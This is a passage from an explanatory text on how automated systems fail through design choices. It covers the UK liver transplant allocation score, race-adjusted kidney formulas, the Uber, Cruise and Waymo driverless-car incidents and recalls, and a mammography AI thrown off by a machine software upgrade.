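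Evidence also supported the scheme as a whole. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation that compared the three goals with the regional system. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life. Deaths on the list did fall after the launch. Narayanan and colleagues accept this but suspect that the score's prediction of post-transplant survival contributed little to the fall. National sharing began at the same time and could have helped urgent patients in regions that had been short of livers.

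### The effect on younger patients

Attia, a critic of the score, led a modelling study of its effect on age groups, published in 2024. It used the records of 1,808 patients whom the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002, combined with synthetic data for the details those records lacked. The older and younger groups had equally severe liver disease on the UK's standard severity scale, UKELD, with a median of 56 in each. Their median predictions and scores were far apart:

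| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

Survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days between the groups, while survival without one differs by 598 days, so almost the whole gap in scores comes from the waiting-list model. About 85% of recipients live at least five years, so nearly everyone gets close to the maximum for survival with a transplant, and that term hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues point out that a score designed to measure benefit therefore mostly measures urgency.

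The age gap has two causes. The waiting-list model predicts that older patients will die much sooner than equally sick younger ones. This prediction may be partly true and partly a result of biased waiting-list data. The five-year limit also excludes the extra decades that younger patients could live, which could have offset this difference.

In the modelling, many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease, to be likely to get a liver offer, while some older patients could get there with a score below 49, the minimum for joining the list. A hepatologist at the University of Birmingham went further than the modelling supports when he or she told the Financial Times in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. People aged 17 to 49 made up 31% of the patients in NHS Blood and Transplant's data for 2018–19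 and 28% of those who received a transplant, though some may not have been selected through the score.

This evidence shows a change in who waits, but it does not identify a particular patient who died because of the limit. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, a patient who received a transplant at 39 describes spending more than three years on the list, too ill to work for much of that time.

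### Liver cancer and the choice of a baseline year

The waiting-list model also predicted longer survival for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it, as *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) showed. Longer predicted survival means a lower score, and cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. Using separate models for patients with and without cancer may have hidden the problem. As Narayanan and colleagues explain, each model could look sensible on its own, and the fault appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

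Cancer patients' livers often work better than those of other patients on the list, so on average they gain less from a transplant, according to *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*. This is an argument for giving them somewhat lower priority, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to a patient's record, with everything else unchanged, should lengthen their predicted survival.

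When statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant tried to update the model, they found that its results depended heavily on which year the reference patient joined the list, a choice few people outside the team would have noticed. The model starts with a survival curve for this patient and adjusts the risk up or down for everyone else. For patients without cancer, the reference was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease who joined the list in 2006.

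The statisticians simulated the allocation of about 556 livers to a waiting list on which 21% of patients had cancer. With updated data, the score put a cancer patient first for 3% of livers when the baseline was the earliest available year, and for 21% when it was the latest.

They decided that neither curve was reliable and built new ones from published survival figures. The version they recommended put cancer patients first for 15% of livers, up from 5% in a simulation of the existing scheme. Simulated deaths and removals from the list because of worsening illness fell only from 49 to 48 among 1,194 patients. That total alone would have given no reason to prefer either version.

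The correction also reduced younger patients' share of transplants, because people with liver cancer tend to be older. Patients aged 17 to 49 received 24% of transplants in the recommended version, compared with 28% in practice. The paper acknowledged this shift and attributed it to fairer treatment of cancer patients. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022, and the following May it set another factor, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero.

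### The review of the liver scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant then reviewed the whole scheme. In April 2025, the patient organisations asked it to consider giving more weight to years of life gained after the first five, now that more data existed. The review committee had a draft report by September. PSC Support, a charity representing people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties, responded to the draft in *NLOS*. It backed recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, to base the score on need, including quality of life, and to let patients appeal. It also complained that changes NHS Blood and Transplant had already agreed to had still not been made after more than five years.

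A score based on need would remove the disadvantage for younger patients without counting the extra decades they might live. The hypothetical 30-year-old and 62-year-old would rank equally if they were equally ill. Counting more future years, as the charities requested in April, would favour the younger patient, so the two remedies reflect different ideas of fairness.

At the end of 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and the work would move to implementation. In July 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant still stated on its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page that it used the Transplant Benefit Score to match livers to patients.

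### Asthma and pneumonia

Narayanan and colleagues compare the cancer error to an older case in which a model predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of complications than those without it. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals sent the patients with asthma to intensive care, where better care lowered their risk.

In a hypothetical example, 15 in 100 asthma patients would die on an ordinary ward, but they go to intensive care, which lowers their death rate to 5 in 100. Other patients stay on the ward, where 10 in 100 die. A model trained on these deaths would correctly predict that asthma patients have half the risk of the others. A hospital that used it to decide who could skip intensive care would send asthma patients to the ward first and triple their death rate.

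The developers had little choice of target, because records contain only what happened under the care each patient received, and the hospital needed to know what would happen without that care. People spotted the problem before the model went into use, so it harmed nobody. Narayanan and colleagues note that the case is now a standard argument for models whose workings people can inspect. But being able to inspect a model doesn't guarantee that people will find its errors quickly, since the liver score's formulas were open to inspection and the cancer error still went unnoticed for years.

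### The race multiplier in kidney formulas

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A formula that US hospitals adopted widely after 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had fitted it to studies in which Black participants had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The multiplier made the formula more accurate for Black participants as a group, but it used race as a stand-in for physical differences that vary widely between individuals.

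The race adjustment to estimated kidney function mattered most near a cut-off. US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose result was 18 before the adjustment got 18 × 1.159 = 20.9 after it and did not qualify, while a White patient with the same blood test result, age and sex did. Waiting time counts towards priority, so a late start could mean a later transplant.

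Researchers published a version of the formula without race in 2021, and the US transplant network banned race-based formulas for listing the following year. From January 2023, the network also required hospitals to identify Black patients on their lists whom the old formula had held back and to apply to restore their lost waiting time, which moved those patients up the queue.

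## Memory, delay and fallback rules in driverless cars

A driverless car's rules for memory, delay and fallback take effect within seconds, often before a person can step in. Nobody can undo a crash afterward, whereas the US transplant network could give kidney patients back the waiting time they had lost under a race-based formula.

Several of these rules combined in the crash of Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, the car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the road was dry and lit, and that the car's software recorded no sensor or system failure. The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's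 design choices and risk management.

### The last 5.6 seconds

Investigators used the car's own data to reconstruct what its software did:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
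| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
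| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car first detected the woman from about 107 metres away and kept detecting her until the impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. It slowed slightly before the emergency because it was due to turn right at the next junction, not because of her.

### Discarded positions and missing goals

Software needs at least two of an object's positions, and the time between them, to work out where the object is heading. Uber's system stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed, and the woman's label changed at least seven times. After most of those changes, the system had only one usable position and couldn't calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was.

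The measurements in the NTSB's report show how much information this rule discarded. When the car first detected the woman, she was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. About 1.7 seconds later, she was just entering the left through lane, which began about 6 metres from that kerb, so she was walking at roughly 1.8 metres per second. The lane was 4.1 metres wide. At that speed she would need 2.3 seconds to cross it and would enter the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before impact. The system actually detected her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

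These distances are approximate, but the calculation needs only two positions and a division. The car could have done this while still 74 metres away, and it needed only about 42 metres to stop, even within Uber's own limits on braking.

The NTSB describes the rule but not Uber's reason for it. One plausible reason is that a new label can mean the sensors have picked up a different object, and the old positions would then produce a false path. But a label can also change because two labels fit the same object about equally well. Uber's rule discarded the object's past positions even in that case, when they were more reliable than its label.

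Uber's system treated objects labelled "other" as stationary because it couldn't predict where an unidentified object was likely to go. That was a good reason to leave out a destination, but not to assume that the object was still. The assumption did the most damage 1.5 seconds before impact, when the system planned to steer to the right of what it treated as a stationary object. The woman was walking from the car's left to its right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading. Within 0.3 seconds the plan had become impossible, and the system detected an emergency only then.

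Uber's software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from crosswalks. According to the NTSB, this omission contributed to the system's failures to label the woman correctly and to predict her path. The NTSB gives no reason for it, and Uber had plenty of evidence that people cross elsewhere. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, operators said they met jaywalkers routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

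### The one-second delay

Uber's system suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and the car travelled about 19 metres in that time. Uber expected the operator to have noticed the danger already, so the system gave no alert when the delay began.

An alert at that moment would probably have come too late anyway. Cruise, another driverless-car company, released an engineering analysis of one of its own crashes (Cruise, 2024). It cites research in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to a hazard they expected and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected one at night. One second is therefore enough for an operator who is already reacting, but not for one who needs a warning.

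Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. A car that brakes hard for no reason can injure its occupants or be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking, so the figure doesn't measure the danger from false alarms. The agency accepted that a short delay may be reasonable in an experimental system, but it criticized Uber for combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when this would only make a crash less severe.

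Removing the delay alone would have changed little. From 43 mph, a car braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared needs almost 27 metres to stop, and the car had about 22 metres left when it detected the emergency. Since full braking would not have prevented the collision, the rule called for an alert and a gradual slowdown instead. NTSB gives no separate reason for this rule. Concern about false alarms could explain it, but oddly, the rule makes a car brake as hard as the system allows when it can just avoid hitting someone, and slow only gradually when it is a few metres closer.

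A simplified estimate shows what braking at once could have achieved. If a car travelling at speed v₀ brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d, its remaining speed v is given by:

v² = v₀² − 2ad

- initial speed: 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second
- v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22 ≈ 64.5
- speed at impact: about 8 metres per second, or 18 mph

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. An impact at 18 mph would have had about a fifth of the energy, although this doesn't establish whether she would have survived. Braking would also have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, giving her time to walk a little further.

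The estimate ignores Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up. At 5 metres per second cubed, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 metres per second squared, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. Including that limit changes the result considerably:

| Braking from the moment the system detected the emergency | Estimated speed at impact |
|---|---|
| Full 7 m/s² immediately | 18 mph |
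| Building up at 20 m/s³ | 22 to 24 mph |
| Building up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit | 31 to 35 mph |

The lower figure in each range includes the gentle slowing for the turn, and the higher one assumes the car was not yet braking. Neither includes the moment brakes take to respond. Even so, the figures suggest that the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have removed most of the benefit of braking immediately. To get the 22 to 24 mph result, Uber would have had to change that limit, the one-second delay and the rule against braking to soften a crash.

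### Volvo's emergency braking

Volvo's City Safety system, which could warn the driver and brake automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because they shared radar frequencies and might send conflicting brake commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its City Safety system would have performed. It ran 20 versions of the woman's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles based on the video. In the simulation, the system detected her 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

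Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and that the driver did nothing. The first two assumptions may have improved the simulated results, while the third made them worse. City Safety's pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. According to NTSB, the function could reduce a car's speed by up to 28 mph. A car braking from 43 mph would still be going at least 15 mph, so the simulation's worst cases look optimistic unless they include the car slowing for the turn.

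Independent tests support the general result. Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The European New Car Assessment Programme found that another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph.

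Uber had sound technical reasons not to run its emergency braking alongside Volvo's, but they did not establish that it was safe to switch Volvo's off. The NTSB found that Uber's system was in some respects less capable than the Volvo system it replaced. Uber later resolved the conflicts between the two by moving its radar to a different frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system has priority when both try to brake.

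### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, with new rules:

| Setting | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions when a label changes | Not used | Used |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks | No goal of crossing | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Delay before emergency braking | One second | None |
| Maximum braking | Only if it would prevent a collision | Also to make a collision less severe |
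| Limit on how fast braking builds up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off | On |
| Maximum test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

The company also put a second person back in each car. It cut the braking delay to less than a second and checked the effect before removing it.

Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018. The new version labelled the woman a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her. Uber ran this test itself. The newer software also differed in many ways, so the result can't show how much any one change contributed. For example, a better classifier, rather than the new rules, may have recognised the woman as a pedestrian earlier.

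Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking after it removed the delay, but this result covers only speeds up to 25 mph. At Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. A slower car can therefore track an object for longer before it has to brake hard, which gives a false alarm more time to clear. The NTSB concluded that some of the changes could have directly affected the outcome in Tempe.

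### Cruise and the decision to pull over

The Tempe rules governed what the car did before a collision, but fallback manoeuvres, such as pulling over, can come after one. Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and graded their faults on a five-level scale. A car with the mildest fault could finish its shift, one with a more serious fault pulled over, and one that lost its main driving functions altogether stopped in its lane.

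Cruise faced the same choice in deciding what its cars should do after a collision. Its software rated each collision partly by what the car had hit and which side had taken the impact. It then selected a response, such as an emergency stop or an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moved to the edge of the road. Cruise introduced the second manoeuvre to get cars out of active traffic. This makes sense after many collisions, because other drivers can run into a stationary car, but the car has to move when its software may have misunderstood what just happened.

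On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco junction against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car travelling at 18 mph. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote a report on the crash for Cruise and its owner, and the engineering consultancy Exponent supplied the technical analysis.

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided this second collision either. The woman landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. To avoid her completely, the car would have had to request braking by the time she landed. It began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

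The software then used the object's last tracked position to work out where the impact had occurred. The woman was lying in front of the car, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg bent towards the neighbouring lane. The stored track put her at the side of the car, so the software recorded a side impact. This triggered an outermost lane stop instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

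The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, with the woman underneath it. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to complete the manoeuvre, dragging her about 6 metres and reaching 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. A check for mechanical faults ended the manoeuvre. One rear wheel had been turning at a different rate from the others, which put the car into a fault state 5.8 seconds after contact and made it stop. It came to rest three seconds later.

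The pull-over was also unnecessary, because the car was already in the outermost lane. The digital map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop. Exponent treated the software's misreading of the collision as a side impact as the root cause, and the map error as a contributing factor. On this account, a correct map would probably have kept the car still despite the misreading.

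Cruise had avoided one of Uber's mistakes by having its collision software treat every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, even if it couldn't identify the object. Exponent therefore ruled out the software's changing classification of the woman as a cause of the dragging. The car responded to her as a pedestrian but misjudged her location.

The formula for sepsis alarms could also be used to write a fallback rule that allows for this kind of error. Suppose dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane unnecessarily. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath or against it exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. After any collision with a person, the chance is likely to be higher than that, even if the software places the person at the side. The ratio is invented and ignores the danger that traffic poses to a stopped car, but only a very different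 ratio would justify moving off immediately. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would not have continued without finding out what had happened.

Exponent worked for Cruise and relied on its data, and Cruise redacted much of the technical detail before releasing the report. Nobody disputes that the car dragged the woman, but it is unclear how much this added to her injuries, because two vehicles had already hit her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wrote that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury".

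Cruise responded with a safety recall, a formal notice that a vehicle or device has a safety defect. The remedy may be a software update. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the collision detection subsystem in 950 driverless systems. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise's description of the defect, in which the subsystem could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed still. That wording doesn't rule out pulling over after other kinds of collision. Cruise said in a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International that it had installed an update in its supervised test fleet.

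### A low damage score for a utility pole

A map error also contributed to a much less serious crash in Phoenix. Waymo (2024), Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reported that on 21 May 2024 one of its cars hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The car was empty and nobody was hurt. According to The Robot Report, it was on its way to pick up a passenger and hit the pole at 8 mph. The poles lining both sides of the alley stood level with the road instead of behind a kerb.

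Waymo said its software had assigned the pole a "low damage score". Judging by its name, the score estimates how much harm the car would do or suffer by hitting an object. Driving software commonly compares possible paths by adding up penalties, including penalties for hitting things, so that a car can drive over a plastic bag instead of braking for it. If the score for a solid object is too low, the software can accept a path that runs into it, and the car may hit an object its sensors detected correctly.

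The map should have provided a second safeguard by including a hard road edge between poles and the surface the car could drive on, but in this alley it did not. Waymo corrected both the software and the map. NHTSA lists 672 affected systems and reports that Waymo had updated all of them by 6 June, 16 days after the crash.

*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, suggests that the same car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. If so, the crash required both a pull-over and a pole in an area that the map showed as safe. The post also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles got through code review, simulation and road testing. Part of the answer is that on streets where the map had a hard edge in front of every pole, the car would have stayed clear of the poles whatever their score, so road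 tests there would not have revealed the error.

### Slowing for floodwater

In 2026, Waymo recalled the software in 3,791 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a lane that could be too flooded to drive through. On 20 April, an empty car came to such a lane on a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The filing states that driving into deep floodwater can lead to a loss of control, but it reports no injury.

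The car had detected the hazard, so the problem lay at least partly in what it did next. Waymo's filing leaves the cause blank and does not explain why the car was allowed to continue. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road exposes a car to traffic from behind, while most standing water is shallow enough to drive through. Slowing down would be a compromise between stopping for every puddle and ignoring floods, but a slower car still ends up in the water when it is too deep to cross. Uber's gradual slowdown in Tempe had the same weakness, because it reduced the car's speed too little to help if the hazard was real.

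On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The temporary restriction means cars will meet fewer floods, but a car that meets one unexpectedly may still respond in the same way.

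### An officer temporarily out of view

In November 2026, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for how cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the second recall followed a collision. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, two weeks before the announcement.

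Waymo's account, as reported, gives no technical cause, so it is unclear whether this was another case of lost tracking history. The car may have stopped tracking the officer, or it may have kept track of the officer's position but applied the wrong rule once it could no longer see any signals. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if a car loses sight of the person directing traffic, but he does not claim that this explains the collision.

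Any car that obeys hand signals needs a rule for how long a signal stays valid after the person giving it disappears from view. If that time is too short, the car may go back to obeying the traffic lights halfway through a junction, and if it is too long, the car may keep going after the person has signalled it to stop.

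## Updates that change how another part behaves

Companies usually fix faults like these with software updates, but an update can also create a fault, sometimes in a part of the system that nobody edited. According to Skeel, the Patriot battery at Dhahran would have tracked the Scud better without its half-finished timing update.

Machine-learning engineers call this problem "changing anything changes everything". It arises because engineers usually pick a threshold by watching what the system does, so they allow, often without knowing it, for the errors of the part that supplies the score. If that part tends to score too low, they will settle on a low threshold, and the scores from a more accurate replacement will exceed it too often.

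Training a model gives each input a weight that depends on all the other inputs. If a laboratory changes a blood test so that it reads higher, a model trained on the old readings will misjudge patients even though its code has not changed. Retraining it on the new readings may also change the weights of its other inputs.

Testing each part separately doesn't reveal the problem. The engineers who improve a predictor compare its estimates with what happened and find that the errors are smaller. The engineers who maintain the rule that uses these estimates test it on the same inputs as before and get the same decisions. Both tests pass, but neither runs the old rule on the new estimates.

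### A better prediction and a worse decision

Suppose a driverless car has a rule to drive on if the estimated chance that it is blocking a bus exceeds 0.5. When the car is waiting for a stopped school bus, the old predictor estimates that chance at 0.3, so the car stays where it is. The car is actually blocking the bus in 60 of every 100 such encounters. Engineers then install a new predictor that gives the correct figure, 0.6, so the car drives on while children are still boarding.

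A common way to score such a predictor is to square the gap between each estimate and the outcome, counting 1 if the car was blocking the bus and 0 if it wasn't, and then take the average:

- old predictor: 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33
- new predictor: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

| | Old predictor | New predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of blocking the bus | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average squared error | 0.33 | 0.24 |
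| Cars that drive on, out of 100 | 0 | 100 |

The predictor's error fell by more than a quarter, but the car went from always obeying the law to always breaking it. The rule was wrong from the start, because a car has to wait for a school bus whether or not the bus is in its way, but the old predictor's error had hidden the mistake. Real estimates would vary from one encounter to the next, so a real fleet's behavior would change less abruptly.

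Engineers could raise the threshold to 0.7, but that would work only until someone improved the predictor again. A more reliable fix is a second rule that overrides the first and keeps the car stopped while the bus is signalling. This rule doesn't depend on the predictor's estimate, although the car still has to recognise the signal.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

When a US school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and drivers generally have to stop and wait. Waymo's software also had features to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo described how the two duties conflicted.

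On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Using those predictions, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. The cars already had features for making way, but this behaviour began with the new release.

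| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software |
| Mid-September | The release reaches the fleet broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on while the stop arm is out |
| 25 September | First of 12 traffic citations |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix ahead of the normal release schedule |
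| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a safety recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the repair. Waymo's driverless fleet was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). That works out to roughly one citation per 1.3 million miles. Test drives of tens of thousands of miles would probably have missed a fault that rare. But mileage is a poor measure here because only encounters with stopped school buses matter, and engineers can simulate as many of those as they like.

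NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, after a news report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. An unsupervised Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front and drove down the road past the left side of the bus. On the way, it passed close to children getting off.

Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour and pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but a bus can hide a child from sensors as well as from a human driver. The law makes traffic wait so that safety doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. The evidence shows traffic violations, some close to children, but no injuries.

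It is unclear from Waymo's account whether the new predictions were more accurate overall, as in the invented example, or just worse around school buses. Either way, the software already ranked making way for other vehicles above waiting for the bus, or had no ranking at all, and this did no visible harm until the predictions changed. After Waymo's fix, keeping out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying still for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. A wrong order of priority also contributed to a 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, where cars sometimes put avoiding other hazards ahead of a lane closure, according to NHTSA (2026).

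### Incidents after the fix

When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it expressed confidence in its fixes and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin school district had by then counted 19 incidents. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, reported that five of them came after Waymo had said software updates would solve the problem. By early January, the district's count had reached 20, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

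Some of these incidents may have been unrelated to the August release. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations and Austin's recorded 19, about twice the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the release. Some of the other violations may never have led to a citation, but some may have had other causes. For example, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and passed it only after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" when asked whether the bus had active signals. A better order of priority inside the car would not have prevented that violation.

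Investigators need to know exactly what software each car was running at the time of an incident to tell one cause from another. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the version in use at each incident, in enough detail to show individual updates. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, with the date, the reason and the vehicles that received it, and for any changes planned over the next 120 days. NHTSA also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let it calculate a rate per encounter.

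On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the remedy had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reported that the agency also wants to find out what caused the later incidents.

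A majority of the incidents came after the fix, but that period was also much longer. Schools were open for about nine weeks between the broad release and the completed fix, and for roughly 35 weeks between the fix and the query. If the number of cars and the rate at which they passed buses had stayed the same, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. A share only slightly above half would mean that the rate had fallen considerably. But even one later incident shows that cars were still passing stopped buses after a remedy that Waymo had called sufficient.

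Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody noticing and reporting the car. Waymo found the first known event through internal monitoring, and it drew no citation. The share of stopped buses for which the cars failed to wait would be better evidence than the number of citations.

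### An upgrade to mammography machines

Waymo controlled both the predictor and the rule. Hospitals often connect products from different companies, and a company that updates one product may not know what its customers have connected to it.

Researchers in north-east Scotland found such a case while testing Mia, a commercial AI that reads mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. They ran it on stored images from 55,916 women routinely screened between April 2016 and March 2019, so its output didn't affect anyone's care. Two human readers had originally examined each woman's images, with a third settling disagreements, and the screening service had recalled 5.0% of the women for further tests.

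The AI system Mia gives each woman's images a score between 0 and 1, and its developer had set the threshold for flagging a woman at 0.1117. On the Scottish images, Mia flagged 47.7% of women at that threshold. Nobody had previously evaluated it on images from the model of machine that took them. It still ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95, and the developer used a sample of the images to calculate a local threshold of 0.2938.

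With the local threshold in place, the researchers noticed that the share of women flagged had jumped at four of the five machines, each on a different date. Mia had not changed, but information stored with the images showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8.

| Share of women flagged each month | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
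| Mia, at a threshold of 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |

The upgrades happened at different times, so a sudden change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. The upgrade included several enhancements that may have changed how the images looked. Human readers did not become less accurate, so monitoring their results would not have revealed the problem with the AI.

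The repair was to use two thresholds, 0.2712 for images taken before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those taken after it. The researchers compared the results on 45,444 women, including 303 whose cancers the screening service had found:

| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, developer's original threshold | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 |
| Mia, separate thresholds before and after the upgrade | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 |
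| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 |

The new thresholds flagged about 16,000 fewer women and 21 fewer cancers, or roughly 760 fewer women for each cancer no longer flagged. They also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds after human readers had cleared the images.

A clinic would struggle to repeat this repair after every upgrade. Screening found cancer in about 8 women per 1,000, so a clinic would have to screen more than 12,000 women to find 100 cancers for setting a threshold. Even in this study, screening had found so few cancers since the upgrade that the researchers gave the developer 35 extra cases from one machine. They tested only one AI product at one screening centre, but later studies have found similar problems elsewhere.

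### New machines and new versions of the AI

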